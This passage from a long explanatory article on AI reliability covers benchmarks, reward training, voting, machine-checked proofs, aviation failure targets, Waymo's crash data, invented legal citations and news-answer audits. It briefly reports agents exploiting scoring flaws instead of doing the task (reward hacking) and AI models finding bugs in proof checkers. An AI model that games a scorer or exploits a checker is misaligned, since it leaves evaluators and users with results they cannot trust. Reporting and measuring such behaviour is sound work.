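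The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, automatic scoring and little need for background knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. A model's 27-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how long a legal or medical task it could complete.

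Rabanser and colleagues report slow gains and METR reports fast ones, a difference that may partly reflect how they measure progress. METR counts every newly completed task as progress, whereas the Princeton consistency score can fall when a model goes from never completing a task to sometimes completing it. Many of a leading model's inconsistent results may come from tasks that earlier models could not do at all. Both sets of results suggest that models are still improving, but neither shows an agent that succeeds every time.

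### Why one release beats another

Successive releases differ in size, data, training and time spent reasoning, and their developers seldom say how much each contributed. The test can also change. METR picks and adjusts a scaffold for each model, so its time horizons measure the model and scaffold together. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each set of tasks, which removes that difference but may suit some models better than others.

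Models can also improve on a test without improving at the work it represents. If the questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. DeepMind keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private for this reason. Agents also sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, a behavior called reward hacking. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to find such runs, and rescores them before the results go into the curve.

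When testers can change one setting on a finished model, as DeepMind did with the amount of reasoning, they can isolate that setting's effect. But they cannot change the model's size or training data, or undo part of its training. They can show that one release fails less often than the last, but finding out why requires experiments by people who control how a model is trained or how its answers are checked.

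## Experiments with reward training, voting and checking

The averaging argument concerns models that only imitate. Developers can also train a model on whether its answers are correct, take a vote among many answers, or discard every answer that fails a check.

### Training on checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a form of post-training for tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems with known answers or code with automatic tests. It repeats three steps over many questions:

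1. The model writes several answers to one question, for example eight.
2. A program gives each answer one point if it is correct and none if it is wrong.
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that correct answers become more probable and wrong ones less probable.

The score in reward training does not depend on how common an answer is. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and makes one particular mistake 50 percent of the time. Perfect imitation preserves those proportions, and at a low temperature the model almost always makes the mistake. Reward training pushes the model towards the right answer even though it is not the most common one.

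Developers can also penalise departures from the starting model, with a penalty of strength β, as in preference training. The best solution then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question:

p/(1 − p) = e^(1/β) × p₀/(1 − p₀)

Here p₀ and p are the chances of a correct answer before and after training. At β = 0.2 the factor is about 148, so training raises a success rate of 30 percent to 98 percent and a rate of 1 percent to 60 percent.

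Real training falls short of this because it learns only from answers the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 99 percent of eight-answer batches will contain no correct answer. All eight answers in such a batch get the same score, so the batch carries no information about which was better.

### New ability or greater consistency

Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more consistent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k. If training had created a new ability, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts.

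Researchers compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reward training, on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On the Minerva maths test, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

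Lucky guesses could have inflated the starting models' results, since a program that marks only the final answer accepts correct numbers reached by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school maths problems, the starting and trained models had each solved 25 of these. The starting model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23.

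Training on a stronger model's solutions did better by this measure. A model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model, whether it had few attempts or many. This training extended what the model could do, whereas reward training mostly made it more consistent on problems it could already solve.

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its starting model never solved, however many attempts they allowed. That starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the two experiments started from different kinds of model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues, against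 Yue and colleagues, that reward training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if the training follows a curriculum, or planned order of problems.

The order of the problems could matter because training needs correct answers to reinforce. If practice on easier problems raises success on a hard one from one in a thousand to one in twenty, the chance that eight answers include a correct one rises from under 1 percent to 34 percent. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed is therefore better evidence about the training methods of early 2025 than about a permanent limit.

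In any case, reliability requires greater consistency. For example, a starting model might solve each problem in a set on 10 percent of attempts. After reward training, it might succeed on 90 percent of attempts at 80 percent of the problems and never solve the rest.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10% | 72% |
| pass@100 | more than 99.9% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 0.001% | 47% |

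The trained model is worse only on pass@100, which matters little to anyone who receives a single answer. But training has made the model consistently wrong on a fifth of the problems.

### Repeated sampling

When a program can check answers, a developer can keep sampling until one passes. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. But the average failure rate over a set of problems often falls much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the difference to a small number of problems with extremely low success rates.

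To see why, let the share of problems with a success rate below p be p^b, where b is between 0 and 1. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with success rates well above 1/k and few of those well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore roughly proportional to

k^(−b)

At b = 0.3, a quarter of the problems have success rates below 1 percent, and halving the number of unsolved problems takes about ten times as many attempts. If every problem had a success rate of at least 1 percent, a thousand attempts at each would leave fewer than one in 20,000 unsolved.

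Progress slows even though nothing is averaged, as in Hutter's account of learning from rare items. Failures level off above zero only if the model has no chance of solving some problems.

### Voting and shared errors

Without an automatic check, a developer can still sample several answers and keep the most common one. Sampling at a low temperature does something similar implicitly. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60 percent of the time. A majority of 11 independent answers is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If the model picks the right one only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time with 11 answers and about 2 percent with 101.

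Voting among different models helps more if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one large collection of test results, two models gave the same answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Counting only the questions that both models get wrong is important because two models that are each right 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 90 percent of all questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

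Models from the same developer or with the same basic design made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Some of the similarity may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often closer to the truth than the others and may attract the better models.

### A million steps without an error

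Voting at every step can stop a mistake before it affects later steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution nearly always failed beyond five or six disks.

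Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, for each vote on each move. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it first gains a lead of k votes is

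1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99 percent accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99.

| Required lead | Wrong decisions | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues calculated that GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on these small steps for a lead of three votes to give at least a 95 percent chance of success. The system then completed all the moves without error.

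The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. At 99 percent accuracy, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger. But the number of calls rises exponentially with the number of moves each call must produce. If a call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy each, only about one attempt in 23,000 would get them all right, so collecting enough matching votes would take impractically many calls.

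The method also needs errors that differ between attempts. Meyerson and colleagues found more moves than expected on which the first two votes were both wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, which reduced repeated errors. One move still took 18 rounds. If a wrong answer had been more likely than the right one on any move, voting would probably have chosen it, and requiring a larger lead would have made that more likely.

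The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A few words can describe the whole position, the researchers supplied the strategy, and a program can tell whether two answers match exactly. A simple conventional program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and they tested only the first at this scale. The experiment shows that a model's error rate per step doesn't have to make a long task fail, but it leaves open how many real jobs divide into steps this small and easy to state.

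### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics and software, a program can check the reasoning itself. A formal proof sets out an argument in a language such as Lean, down to the axioms and basic rules of logic, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. Writing such proofs used to be slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labour. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a formal proof of that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

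Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, until November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct.

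The training data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude had none to copy or average. The result is nothing like typical mathematical writing. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof is a clear counterexample to the claim that AI cannot excel at anything, though Claude did not work alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is much weaker evidence about how often Claude makes mistakes, because a finished proof omits the failed attempts before it.

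Formal proofs can also rule out rare errors in software. Developers often test programs by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes.

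OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. A million successful test runs can show only that crashes are rare, whereas a valid proof rules them out for every input it covers, including untested ones. The model can make many mistakes while writing a proof without undermining the result, because the checker rejects invalid proofs, however convincing they look.

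### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker guarantees that the stated theorem follows from the axioms, but not that this is the theorem people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

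Lean would accept that statement as a well-formed claim but reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so the risk was that readers would assume "checked in Lean" covered the whole paper.

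Experts had already vetted a statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also recorded that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled and that its main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

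Checkers can contain bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in discoveries of such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being told to. One safeguard is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

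For software, the gap between what people want and what a proof covers is usually wider. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Anthropic project illustrates their point. A library that always returned a blank image could satisfy a guarantee that it never crashes. The guarantee also applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it holds on a real machine only as far as the model matches that machine.

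### Where checking is difficult

The success of these methods depends on how often a check lets wrong answers through. If a model is right with probability p, and a checker accepts all right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a checker that misses one wrong answer in a thousand reduces the error rate among accepted answers from 10 percent to about 0.01 percent. A checker that misses half of the wrong answers reduces it only to about 5 percent. Hard problems need much stricter checks. If only one attempt in a thousand is right and the checker misses 1 percent of wrong answers, about 91 percent of accepted answers are wrong. More sampling doesn't lower that share, because it adds right and wrong accepted answers in the same ratio as before.

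A sound proof checker has an f of practically zero for the stated theorem. Tests of a program's output can miss more errors, and most essays, business plans and legal arguments have no decisive test. Developers can use a second language model as the judge, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* warns that shared mistakes make this less effective. If the judge tends to accept the same falsehoods that the writer produces, f is highest for the errors the writer makes most often.

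Some methods still help in these cases. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces random errors, and Kalai and colleagues prevented some errors by having models abstain when two answers disagreed. Training on human ratings can improve work that no program can mark, though the model also learns the raters' biases. None of these experiments reached error rates close to those of step-by-step voting on the Hanoi puzzle or machine-checked proofs.

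## Records from deployed systems

Engineers accept that complex machines in daily use will sometimes fail. They set a maximum rate for each kind of failure, depending on how much harm it would do, and look for evidence that the machines stay below that rate.

### Targets for rare failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out its targets for large aircraft in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Each target applies to a "failure condition", meaning one way the aircraft's systems can fail.

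| Severity | Typical harm | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The same approach would allow a chatbot far more misspelled names than invented court rulings.

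One in a billion applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the original aim was less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. Assuming that about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each one's share is one per billion flight hours.

Testing alone can't confirm a rate that low. Statisticians estimate how much testing a target needs with the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical paper, recommends to surgeons and traces to a 1983 publication by the statistician Hanley. If none of n independent trials fails, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. The rule comes from finding the failure rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

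(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million attempts takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, about 4.7 million are needed. Showing less than one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 800 years for a thousand aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. The trials must also resemble real use, and any change to the system weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

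The FAA therefore relies heavily on design. Manufacturers must show that no single failure would cause a catastrophe. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That calculation is wrong if one event can disable both parts, so the FAA also asks manufacturers to look for common causes. Voting among language models has the same weakness when the models make the same mistake.

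### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reaching such low failure rates is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, 99 percent reliability adds a second, and 99.9 percent adds a third. In Karpathy's view, "every single nine is the same amount of work", and Tesla gained perhaps two or three during his five years there. He took a faultless ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the product was close, but it took many more years.

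Under this rule, each step prevents fewer failures than the last. Going from 90 to 99 percent reliability prevents 90 failures per thousand attempts, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes the same work and prevents only nine more. But the proportional returns don't diminish, because each step makes failures ten times rarer, and the rule sets no lower limit on the failure rate.

Karpathy's rule implies less work than the scaling curves do. In Hutter's model of learning from rare items, a tenfold cut in errors can take 100 times as much data. If the work per nine grew only tenfold each time, six nines would take 111,111 times as much work as the first, compared with six times as much under Karpathy's rule. One reason for the difference may be that engineers can study and fix particular failures instead of collecting more data until rare cases turn up. The rule is Karpathy's impression from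 experience, and he offered no measurements to support it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the best-measured safety record of any AI system in public use. Waymo's own analysis compares its record over 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, with estimates for human drivers in the same parts of the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
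|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The reduction was largest for the most severe crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The size of the reduction is uncertain because three is a small number, but it is probably between 85 and 99 percent if the human estimate is right.

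The improvement also varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures are 169 and 88, and these collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault, and better driving by Waymo can prevent only some of those in which another driver hit a Waymo car.

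Waymo uses public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers, but its comparison with human drivers is imperfect. It adjusts for location but not for time of day, and the cities get little snow. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo also raises the human injury figures to account for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not suit each city. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in one of them, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

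The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the results cover only surface streets. Even there, an average crash rate can hide the risk that many cars will fail in the same way. Because Waymo's cars share software, many can mishandle the same situation, whereas human drivers vary more. Waymo's city service resembles the fixed deployments in which Arbuzov and colleagues expect a few recurring failures to cause most errors. Adding freeways changes the deployment and can introduce new kinds of failure.

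Waymo's record is good evidence that a system built on machine learning can make severe errors much less often than people do in a limited setting. It doesn't show how often a chatbot will invent a fact, because Waymo's task is much narrower than a chatbot's and a crash is easier to recognise than a false sentence.

### Invented citations

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since collected similar cases from around the world in the database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

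The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But the quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

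Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds more decisions from the latest quarters to the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at only 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then.

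The barrister Matthew Lee's list of UK legal cases involving false AI citations shows no decline so far. It grew from 76 entries in September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem by then. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and its growth depends partly on when Lee finds them.

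Neither list can show which models produced the errors. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. In 466 of them, the database lists the use of AI as implied or the tool as unidentified. An error recorded in 2026 may therefore come from an old model, a free one or a specialised legal product.

Researchers can count invented references more systematically in scientific papers, where they can check every reference and not only those a judge has questioned. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The audit still doesn't give an error rate for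 the models, because nobody knows how many of the references a model wrote or how many invented ones authors removed before submitting.

### Repeated audits of news answers

An audit can measure a rate if it starts with a known number of answers. In February 2025, the BBC published a study of how AI assistants handled news questions, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, extended the work that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For the EBU report, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

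beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 45 percent of the assistants' answers misrepresented the news and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The results were somewhat better than the BBC's earlier ones, but error levels were still high. Two rounds eight months apart are too few to establish a trend, and the later round covered more countries and languages, which complicates the comparison.

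Gemini accounted for much of the problem, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent. Such a large gap suggests differences in how the products find and cite sources, which their developers can change, rather than a limit common to all language models. The results also describe assistants from 2025, and news is an especially hard test because many of the facts are newer than the training data.

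### Error rates and error totals

The number of errors can rise while models become more reliable, if use grows faster than the error rate falls. A chatbot that answers a million questions a month and gets 1 percent of them wrong makes 10,000 errors. If a later version gets only 0.1 percent wrong but answers 20 million questions a month, it makes 20,000.

Lists of incidents add two further complications, because people correct some errors before they do harm and never notice others. The expected number of recorded incidents is

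uses × error rate × share not corrected × share detected and recorded

A change in any of the four terms changes the count. The first term has been growing in law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Calculating an error rate would still require a count of AI-assisted court filings, which the survey doesn't provide. The last term can also change as judges learn to look for fake citations or stop writing about them.

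The rise in Charlotin's total from 712 to 2,334 in eleven months therefore can't show that models became less reliable. A fall in new cases while use is growing is somewhat more informative, because it means fewer errors per use are reaching the record. But the cause could be lawyers checking more carefully rather than models making fewer mistakes. Waymo avoids much of this problem because it knows how many miles its cars have driven. It warns that crash counts can rise because the fleet drives more miles, even when the crash rate per mile falls.

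### Consequences and unforeseen cases

Deployment records are most useful for showing what happens after an error and which failures testers did not anticipate. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers stood by the invented decisions when challenged and submitted apparent copies of them, which ChatGPT had also made up. A test that asks for one citation at a time would not show how one invention appeared to confirm another. Laboratory tests such as those of Rabanser and colleagues can measure failure rates under controlled conditions, but only on tasks researchers thought to include.

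Official records also miss some kinds of harm. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. According to The Verge Today, such delays rarely appear in the crash data that Waymo must report to the federal government. The company's injury rate could be accurate and still leave out harm from these delays.

Most of the cases missing from court records are ones that people caught in time. If a lawyer checks a draft and deletes an invented ruling, the error does not appear in Charlotin's database, although the model made the same mistake as in a recorded case. People without lawyers may be less likely to catch such mistakes, and they account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted. If more of them use chatbots, the number of recorded cases could rise even if the models stay the same.
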